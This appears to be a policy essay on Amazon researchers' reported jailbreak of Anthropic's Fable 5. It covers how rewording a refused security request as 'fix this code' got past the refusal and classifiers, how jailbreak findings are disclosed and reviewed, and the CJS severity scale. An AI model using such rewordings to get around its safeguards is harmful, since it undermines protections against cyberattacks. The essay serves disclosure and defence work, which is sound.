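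The opposing case doesn't depend on the researchers' intentions. Fable 5 declined to look for security issues in the code but found them when the researchers reworded the request, and an attacker could have typed the same three words. Either the refusal was justified and the rewording defeated it, or it was unjustified and the safeguard stopped honest users but not anyone who rephrased.

Moussouris's own earlier description gives this some support. On 13 June she told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" and get the underlying Mythos model to find vulnerabilities. They could have been trying to bypass the guardrails and still have obtained something the guardrails should not have blocked. Still, they sought and got an answer that Fable 5 had refused to give.

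Part of the trouble is that people define "jailbreak" differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a jailbreak as extra content that a user wraps around a forbidden prompt to trick the system into answering. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a block of text that early ChatGPT users could add to almost any forbidden question. "Fix this code" hardly fits that definition, since it is shorter than the request it replaced and sincerely describes what the user wants.

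Anthropic has used at least two definitions of a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Amazon's finding would not meet that definition. But on 12 June Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and on 30 June it described Amazon's technique as a method of bypassing the safeguards, though only a minor one.

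Anthropic also told SecurityWeek that the separate classifiers keep working even when a user talks the model out of a refusal. Moussouris writes only that Fable 5 "refused" the first request, so it is unclear whether the model declined or a classifier stopped it. Anthropic later said the finding fell within the classifiers' safety margin, which suggests that the classifiers were involved, and not just the model's own refusal.

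Amazon probably found a jailbreak under the broad definition, which covers any prompting that obtains what the model's developer meant to block. The best evidence is the exploit demonstration, because exploit development is on Anthropic's list of things to block. Moussouris is more persuasive about the patches, because a programmer who asks for a bug fix and gets one has not bypassed any safeguard.

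The disagreement about danger is more important, and the word "bypass" does little to resolve it. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports White House adviser David Sacks's argument that a bypass enabling the operation of a cyberweapon could hardly be anything but serious. That argument applies only if this bypass enabled someone to operate a cyberweapon. Sources told Axios that Amazon's researchers had gained access to "portions" of Mythos, but this could mean very little. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so every answer from Fable 5, even a harmless one, comes from the model underlying Mythos. The danger depends on whether the answer required skills that weaker models lack.

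The public accounts suggest that the technique Moussouris described did not unlock what Mythos was notable for, which was finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into an attack without human help. Kahn makes this point, and in Moussouris's account, people had to do several steps by hand just to get from patches to test scripts.

The government may have had other evidence. According to AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, which summarises a WIRED report, the National Security Agency concluded that users could disable Fable 5's guardrails and reach restricted capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. If the agency was right, it had found something far more serious than "fix this code", which wouldn't help anyone make a chemical weapon. Moussouris's argument would then be correct about Amazon's report but would not apply to the agency's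 finding. But the agency's evidence isn't public, and Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak's effects were minimal.

Moussouris doesn't claim that the technique is useless to attackers. She told the Washington Examiner that "defense looks a lot like offense in cybersecurity", and she objects that nobody can remove the ability without making models worse at fixing bugs. In a short post with the same title as hers, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) adds that coding models exist to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important ones to fix. A critic could accept all of this and still want Fable 5 to decline the exploit demonstration.

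### Telling a defender from an attacker

Asking users what they are doing might not help developers tell defenders from attackers. Some attackers would lie, and honest programmers who type "fix this code" usually give no reason. Even a true answer might not help much. Amazon's researchers were trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and they did it with a request that programmers make every day. The exchange would count as an attack on the model if judged by their aim, even though the prompt alone looks like routine maintenance.

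Wording is easier for a filter to check, but relying on it can fail badly, as Fable 5 showed. Matt Suiche, a security specialist at the start-up Tolmo, complained that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. The Context (2026) quotes his guess that the trigger "seems to be keyword based" and reports another researcher's complaint that even asking for a code review set it off. Suiche was inferring this from outside, and the classifiers Anthropic describes are more sophisticated than a list of words. But the pattern he noticed fits Amazon's result rather well, since a harmless request that mentioned security was blocked and a request that left the word out went through.

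Anthropic's remedy is a classifier aimed at Amazon's technique, but it is still a filter on requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the model can still find the flaws described in the report, so someone may come up with a third wording that gets past the classifier.

Checking the output instead is an improvement, because a filter that can detect ransomware will block it however the attacker words the request. This works best for code that has few legitimate uses. It works poorly for patches and tests because, as in the shop example, the owner and the attacker receive exactly the same lines. Cloudflare's proofs of concept would also look like an attacker's to a filter that checked only the code. A filter also can't track a harmless-looking script after the user has copied it somewhere else and changed the address it connects to.

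Permission better distinguishes a defender's prompting from a harmful exploit. A tester with a contract and a criminal without one may run identical commands against the same bank, differing only in the contract. Anthropic relies on this distinction for high-risk work, so it intends to block such work in Fable 5 for now. A prompt can't establish whether a contract exists, so someone has to check the user's identity and authority beforehand.

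Requiring proof of permission is practical for a bank's security team but much harder for open-source software, where anyone may look for flaws in the code without asking, and a volunteer may have no employer or contract to show. A strict permission rule would shut out some people who find bugs for free. The rule would also depend on approved users keeping their access to themselves. In April, according to Tom's Hardware's report on Sacks, unauthorised outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach.

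Capability gain is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools and models allow. Assessing it doesn't require knowing the user's motive. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, it hardly matters whether the person asking Fable 5 for it is a criminal. This is the best of the tests for judging Amazon's finding, and the one that most supports Anthropic's case.

However, it doesn't identify defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said publicly that it had used an earlier version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in a single release. Those results were valuable to Mozilla partly because they were hard to get by other means, and would have been valuable to an attacker for the same reason. A rule that blocked every large capability gain would block the most useful defensive work first.

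A filter also can't measure capability gain while a user waits for an answer. Fable 5 has to answer or refuse before anyone can test whether GPT-5.5 would have found the same flaw. Anthropic could make that comparison for Amazon's vulnerabilities because it had a fixed set of them in a report and more than two weeks to test other models.

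## Who checks a jailbreak claim, and what can outside experts establish?

Repeating Anthropic's comparison with weaker models requires the prompts and code in Amazon's report, which very few people have. Amazon's researchers wrote the report, Anthropic reran its tasks, and officials acted on it, so none of them was a neutral judge. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* notes that Amazon is also Anthropic's largest investor and its cloud host, which made Amazon's position especially awkward. Outside the dispute, the public heard from one security expert who had read the report and from a much larger group, most of whom had not.

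### The only known outside reader

Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris privately, apparently before the government's order. In her Luta Security post, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

Most people would shortlist her for the job. She created the first bug bounties (programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws) at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, so she had ties to both sides.

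Moussouris's views on export controls were already well known. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on such controls, restricted "intrusion software" so broadly that the rules also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders, so Anthropic could have guessed what she would think of an export control on a model that fixes bugs. That is no reason to doubt her description of the report, but an equally qualified reader whom Anthropic had not picked might have disagreed with her.

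Her testimony is strongest on which prompts the researchers used, what kind of code they tested and how much they did by hand. Amazon or Anthropic could have contradicted her on any of this, and Anthropic's later account mostly agrees with hers. She doesn't describe running the prompts herself, and a reader learns only what the researchers tried, so her testimony is weaker on what the technique could do with harder code.

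She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. About two weeks later, Anthropic reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. She was right that a fix would hinder defenders, but Anthropic did block at least this version of the technique.

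Her statements are also hard to combine into a single verdict. In her post she wrote of the find, fix and test work, "That is not a guardrail bypass." But Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models* quotes her telling TechCrunch that "the method in the paper is a guardrail bypass technique". She may have meant that the rewording got round a refusal but the resulting work was ordinary defence. She also gives no success rates. A written review would have had to include them and make her meaning clear.

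### The open letter

On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, and other security leaders published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Turner counted more than 50 signatories in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives, and by 16 June Axios put the number at nearly 150. The signatories included a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency and a Google engineer who founded OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software for bugs.

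The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they said AI had been doing such work "at superhuman levels since last year". They wrote that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review, which several other models, including a Chinese one, could also do.

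They asked the government to lift the controls and to follow four principles in future:

- It should base AI rules on scientific evidence.
- It should make them democratically, with advice from industry and academia.
- It should enforce them openly, with what Defense One (2026) quotes as "appropriate time given to remediate".
- It should restrict models only as far as public safety requires.

Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris, who also signed the letter, acknowledged this and took it as a sign of how strongly her colleagues felt. She said they were risking their good names because, "whatever the paper says, it is not worth kneecapping our defenses". Taken literally, this is a policy view that no jailbreak report could change.

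The signatories were well placed to describe what defenders use these models for, how often Fable 5 blocked them and how other models perform in their own work. But they had little basis for saying what Amazon had found. If 150 people rely on the same two or three accounts of a report, they know no more about it than one person who has read them. Lutnick and Cairncross probably knew more than most of the people writing to them, since The Next Web reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the findings to both men.

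Stamos was better informed than most because he had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and have it find all the security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. His account of what Amazon was not claiming is useful, but it is harder for an outsider to establish what Fable 5 cannot do. The model has the same weights as Mythos 5, so its limits depend on whether the safeguards hold, which was the point in dispute.

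Some critics of the letter also opposed the order. SC Media reports that Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the controls, accused some signatories of playing down capabilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other". One tension is that defenders lose little when Fable 5 goes offline if other models do the same work, yet Joe Levy, a signatory who runs the security company Sophos, wrote separately that "the most capable models are essential to that work".

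The signatories can reasonably reply that a somewhat better tool is still worth having and that the precedent matters more than one model. Stamos told Axios that the government had now established "that American models can't do defensive security research". But "not uniquely good" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". It is also hard to reconcile with the Firefox tests, in which Mythos 5 wrote working exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8, one of the models that the signatories said could produce results equivalent to the jailbreak's.

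### What CAISI tested and what it published

CAISI, which tests AI models for the government, is the obvious body to check a claim like Amazon's. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements, announced in May, that let CAISI evaluate developers' models before and after release. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential.

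The only public account of CAISI's tests on Fable 5 is one sentence from Anthropic, reporting that the researchers thought both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic did not describe the tests, how long they lasted, or what, if anything, got through. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the researchers tried Amazon's technique on code with harder flaws, which would have been the most informative test.

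The new classifier's success rate is a little uncertain. Anthropic put it at over 99%, while CyberScoop reported 99.9%. Both can be true, but a 99% rate lets through one attempt in a hundred, while a 99.9% rate lets through one in a thousand. Both figures are for the specific technique in Amazon's report, so an outsider can learn little from them about how well the classifier would block a reworded version.

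Administration officials apparently directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the June executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the reported pause with Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June. The pause outlasted the Fable 5 dispute. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

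This matters more than usual here because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Its researchers' findings would be awkward for the department if they really thought the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, and for Anthropic if they had reservations.

A foreign institute could provide a second opinion, but only if the developer gives it access. The UK AI Security Institute got further against Fable 5's safeguards before launch than any other outside tester. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

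### How cryptographers reviewed another Anthropic finding

In November 2026 Anthropic arranged a more formal review of a very different finding. Unreleased Claude models had discovered a new quantum attack on problems in lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems of this type. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the company shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. It published the papers two weeks later so that others could check them.

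The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published its verdict the same day in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Its 21 named members serve in a personal capacity. Most work at universities such as MIT and Stanford, and a few work in industry. Several had seen the results from 16 November.

The panel gave reasons that another expert could check. The lattices are built from *k* components, each of size *n*, and the attack takes roughly *n* raised to a power equal to log *n* times a polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed while *n* grows, this increases much more slowly than cryptographers had expected, so the result is important in theory. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by increasing *k*, which makes the attack even slower because *k* is in the exponent. The panel estimated that even 2<sup>1000</sup>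 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical.

A cryptographer who disagreed could point to the faulty step. Outsiders could also check the work without an invitation. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits published his own assessment a day later, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), and likewise concluded that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

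The panel reported Anthropic's claim without vouching for it, writing that the company "said it found no improvement" in attacks by ordinary computers. The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how thorough it was, so the panel urged AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A developer who reports that nobody has found a universal jailbreak could reasonably be asked for the same details.

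The panel has weaknesses of its own. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced it, though he then stressed that it was "not an Anthropic group". Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the panel's website did not explain how it chooses incidents, how it will publish findings or whether it has any formal authority. The site also doesn't explain who chose the members. Readers can still give the assessment a fair amount of trust, because the papers are public and the members have reputations to lose.

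Anthropic could be this open because the attack was useless in practice. Five days later, it was less open about more sensitive discoveries. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

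Secrecy also makes sense for a dangerous jailbreak, since anyone can copy a working prompt, but it is harder to justify for Amazon's report. If Anthropic is right that Haiku 4.5 can reproduce the exploit demonstration and that the new classifier blocks the technique, most of the report should now be safe to publish. If a small change to the prompts could still get past the classifier, Amazon could leave out the prompts and publish the rest.

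### What a credible review would need

If a panel like the cryptographers' had received Amazon's report on 11 June, checking it would have required access to Fable 5 with its safeguards, Mythos 5 without them, and a few weaker models for comparison.

Outside experts could have started by running each prompt many times on every model, with the same hints, and counting how often it worked. Because the report already contained the code and the known flaws, this might have taken a day or two. Trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find would have taken longer, but a panel can publish a provisional answer first, as the cryptographers did with their "initial" assessment.

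A jailbreak is in some ways harder to review than a mathematical proof, which is the same for every reader. A prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and may stop working after the developer updates a classifier. The developer would therefore have to keep the original safeguards available to the panel, and the panel would have to record which version it tested. Otherwise, a reviewer who failed to reproduce the jailbreak could not tell whether the claim was wrong or the developer had fixed the problem.

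Neither the developer, the finder nor the government should choose all the members. Requiring members to declare their connections to AI companies is more practical than requiring them to have none, because most people who understand these systems have worked for an AI company, tested its models or bought its products. At least some members would need security clearance, since the National Security Agency reportedly had its own evidence that Fable 5's guardrails could be disabled.

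The panel could publish the models it compared, the number of attempts, the success rates, the types of flaw and any disagreement among its members without helping attackers. It could withhold the prompts until the developer had a fix. If secret evidence changed its conclusion, it could at least disclose that. The public would then know whether Amazon's finding was enough to explain the government's alarm.

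### How findings reach a reviewer

Amazon could take its finding straight to Anthropic and to cabinet members. Most people who discover a jailbreak have no such contacts, and some have nobody to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe what happens to these people in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Both have reported jailbreaks. They have an interest in getting developers to listen more to people in their line of work, but many of their complaints concern published rules that anyone can look up.

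The table summarises the routes they found in August 2026. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that obliges the finder to keep quiet.

| Developer and subject | Route for reporting a jailbreak | What the finder can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | HackerOne programme, open to anyone | No payment and no NDA; may publish after agreeing the timing, and may tell other affected developers |
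| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | An NDA that covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | An NDA that covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form inside the product | No place to describe the method and no promise of action |
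| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply |
| Meta | None; its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | Nothing |

The SpaceXAI case is the most alarming. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He heard nothing more. We can't tell from one case how the company usually treats such reports, but any functioning system should have picked this one up.

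Having contacts at developers helps only somewhat. Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria that the finder cannot see. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to understate how serious a successful attack is. Anthropic, for example, publicly labeled Amazon's finding a minor jailbreak. The label may well be right, and Anthropic gave more evidence for it than developers usually do. It has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale, which should at least make different companies' grades comparable.

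### Secrecy agreements and legal risk

Security researchers long ago settled on a compromise for ordinary software flaws. The finder tells the company and gives it a limited period, usually a few months, to prepare a fix before the finder may publish. During the wait, the finder can still warn others affected by the flaw.

The AI bounties differ from this by requiring silence indefinitely. Anthropic forbids participants in its weapons programme from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express ...". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms also keep findings from governments and from other developers whose models have the same weakness. If they are right, a bounty participant who told both Anthropic and the government, as Amazon did, would probably have broken the agreement.

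Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, because published instructions for getting weapons advice from a model could do great harm before anyone fixes the flaw. That justifies withholding the prompts and the model's answers, but it hardly justifies concealing that a jailbreak existed and that the company took three months to fix it. Moussouris, whom the essay quotes, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

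Researchers who work outside the bounties risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because to find a jailbreak they have to ask for things that the developer's usage policy forbids. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who test their products in good faith. But AI developers often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes, so the promise may not cover jailbreak research. Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI red-teaming in 2024, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers still can't count on one.

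Fear of liability may discourage companies from answering jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of its model's risks could later help someone prove negligence in court. A company that doesn't reply to a report creates less of a record. This motive is plausible, but the essay offers no direct evidence that any company ignored a report because of it, and understaffing would also leave reports unanswered.

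Poor channels for reporting jailbreaks can make the public less safe. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Other finders post their jailbreaks on X.

### Proposals, replies and later changes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. NDAs should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They should also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. Developers should publish their grading criteria, ideally with an independent expert to hear appeals. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm. Companies should routinely share jailbreak data with each other, which the members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to do.

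Google disagrees with part of this, saying that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's two-week fix for Amazon's technique partly supports them, though it blocked just one technique and increased false positives. Reports of a jailbreak are still useful even if fixing it takes years.

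Anthropic has moved further, at least on cyber. Its HackerOne programme already meets several of the essay's demands, and the company promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure Anthropic faced after the Fable 5 order. They point out that its weapons bounty, which covers dangers at least as serious, kept its strict NDA.

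Anthropic may also come to depend less on outsiders to find jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the system did better in all but one comparison. That is good news for finding weaknesses early, but it doesn't make checking more independent, because Anthropic owns the system, compares the results and decides what to publish.

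For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would grade them against one standard, notify all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at once, and let the finder publish after a limited embargo. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. They based the idea on the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute, which has done similar work for software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities made a first attempt to connect AI flaw reporting to the center. They released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, though developers can choose whether to respond.

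A clearinghouse would fill much of the gap that the Fable 5 case exposed, since its graders would have the evidence and no model of their own to defend. However, the participating companies would pay the bounties, so it would need some protection from their influence. The plan to notify governments at the same time as developers is also risky. Amazon did nearly that in June, and the government restricted both models about a day after Jassy's call, long before Anthropic had a fix. An embargo can keep researchers from publishing too soon, but a private clearinghouse would have no power to delay a government's response.

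## How is the severity of a jailbreak measured?

There was no agreed scale for jailbreak severity in June 2026, when Anthropic called Amazon's finding narrow and officials called it a national security threat. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. Within days it published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

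### The four axes

A scorer gives the jailbreak points on four axes. The table shows what earns a low or high score on each. It combines the draft's criteria with the shorter ones from Anthropic's 30 June post, which the security newsletter Resilient Cyber reproduces in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
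| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

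Capability gain has a maximum of 4. The scorer compares the jailbroken model with what attackers already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit kits and other AI models. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists fifty suspected flaws and only two are real, an attacker still needs an expert to pick out the two.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. For example, a jailbreak might take a week of clever prompting and produce an exploit that few human specialists could write. It would score high on capability gain because it replaces hacking skill, but low on ease of weaponization because it demands skill with language models.

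Ease and discoverability are also scored separately. Anthropic scores how easy a jailbreak is to weaponize once an attacker knows the technique. A prompt that took a team three months to find, but then works every time, is easy to weaponize and hard to discover. If somebody posts it on X, its discoverability score goes up even though the model hasn't changed. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate level of discoverability for techniques that ordinary red-teaming would find.

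Anthropic gives more weight to a jailbreak's help to experts than to its help to novices. That makes sense for a model whose special skill is writing difficult exploits, but it may understate the severity of a jailbreak that lets thousands of amateurs run simple attacks. The breadth axis would capture some of that danger if the technique worked on many targets, but no axis measures how many people a jailbreak helps.

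### From points to a level

The scorer adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. Mitchell reports that Anthropic would give the top level, CJS-4, to a publicly shared prompt that disables the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessment ends and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to explain a harmless case of SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands into something like a web form. Common tutorials already teach this attack.

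In all other cases the provisional level is a floor. Reviewers may raise it if they think the points understate the danger, but they may never lower it. Anthropic gives some possible reasons for raising it:

- The jailbreak produced something alarming in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- No fix is likely soon, because the technique relies on one of the model's fundamental abilities.
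- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings into something materially worse.

The floor is a sensible precaution because developers will often apply the scale to their own models. It stops a company from calculating that a jailbreak is critical and then rating it medium. But the company can still be too lenient when it assigns the points, and the temptation is greatest on capability gain, where a score of zero determines the rating by itself.

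It is also unclear whether reviewers are allowed to raise a level after a score of zero. Anthropic's phrase "the scoring stops here" suggests that they are not. If so, a bypass that is useless alone but dangerous when combined with another would stay at CJS-0, even though Anthropic gives combinations as one reason to raise a level.

### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to log events. An attacker who got a program to log specially written text could make it run the attacker's own code. *APACHE LOG4J RCE*, a post by the security company Checkmarx, gives the flaw a score of 10, the highest possible, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws.

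Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. The capability gain would have been large, since the attacker could have broken into a great many companies' systems before anyone could patch them.

The other axes might have lowered the total. If the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, and if it took months of secret work, it would also score zero for discoverability. A modest total would be far too low for such a find, and Anthropic's first reason for raising a level fits this case almost exactly.

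If someone used a jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the finding would be CJS-0. Every scanner already detects the vulnerability, so the capability gain would be zero. Anthropic stresses that the model does the same thing in both cases and only the baseline has changed.

Log4Shell keeps its CVSS score of 10 because an unpatched server is as easy to break into as it was in 2021. CJS-0 means only that the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, so the flaw itself can still be dangerous.

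### Amazon's finding on the same scale

The scores in the table below are unofficial. The middle column applies Anthropic's criteria to the public accounts of Amazon's test. The right-hand column shows how the same test would score if no other available model or tool could have found the flaws.

| Axis | As reported | If nothing else could find the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration | 3, or 4 if the flaws were severe |
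| Breadth | Low: several flaws, but mostly one kind of task | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | Middling: a short prompt finds the flaws, but people did later steps by hand | Middling |
| Discoverability | High: any programmer might type "fix this code" | High |
| Level | CJS-0 | Roughly CJS-2 or CJS-3, with reasons to consider raising it |

As reported, the finding rates at the bottom of the scale despite a high score for discoverability, because of the rule about zero capability gain. Without that rule, the finding would have earned a fair number of points on the other axes and might have rated higher for being easy to do, even though it gave attackers nothing they lacked.

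Changing that one fact could raise the finding by two or three levels. If the flaws were also critical and in widely used software, reviewers would have good reason to choose CJS-4. They might also consider whether a fix was likely soon. Moussouris's doubts about that would support a higher level, but only until Anthropic had its new classifier about two weeks later.

The discoverability score is debatable. Before the dispute became public, Amazon was a trusted reporter keeping its technique confidential, which scores zero under Anthropic's wording. But the technique was so simple that it might as well have been public, which scores full points. The high score seems right, because others could type the same three ordinary words whether or not Amazon disclosed them.

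The capability gain was the hardest score to settle in June. Anthropic told officials on the 12th that other models could do the same, but it didn't publish its comparison until the 30th. Someone scoring the finding on the first evening could reasonably have given a range from CJS-0 to CJS-3. Officials would have known from such a wide range which test to run first.

The zero in the middle column applies only to the flaws in Amazon's report, and results on harder code would need a new score. The result is also weak evidence that the scale works, because Anthropic had argued since 12 June that the finding added nothing to what other models offered, and then helped write a scale on which that argument is decisive. Amazon also helped draft the scale, but this is only somewhat reassuring because it has a stake in Anthropic.

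The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it would describe only part of the bypass that the National Security Agency reportedly found, which extended to chemistry and biology.

### Who chooses the baseline?

A zero for capability gain overrides everything else, so the most important scoring decision is what to compare the model with. Anthropic's comparison for the exploit demonstration used eight models, five of them its own. Including its own models is fair because attackers can use them too, but it lets a developer raise the baseline by releasing a model. A company that sold a capable, poorly protected model could later cite it as proof that a jailbreak of its next model added no capability.

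The same thing can happen between companies. If two companies release models that are equally good at writing exploits, and each model has a jailbreak that unlocks the skill, the first company can say its jailbreak adds nothing because attackers could use the second model, and the second company can say the reverse. Both jailbreaks would then get CJS-0, even though attackers could do something they couldn't do before either model came out. Counting only what other models do without a jailbreak would avoid this, but Anthropic's criteria don't clearly require it.

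Developers had already faced this problem when deciding how much risk a new model may add. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) compares fixed baselines with moving ones. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline adjusts as conditions change but allows "risk creep", in which each model is only a little more dangerous than the last but the total risk keeps growing. The Forum called the choice between them an open question.

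A moving baseline better measures what an attacker gains from a jailbreak today. Taking Fable 5 offline does little good if the attacker can switch to Kimi K2.7. A fixed baseline better shows whether the whole industry has become more dangerous over a year. Scorers could report both, with the date of each baseline and the models in it.

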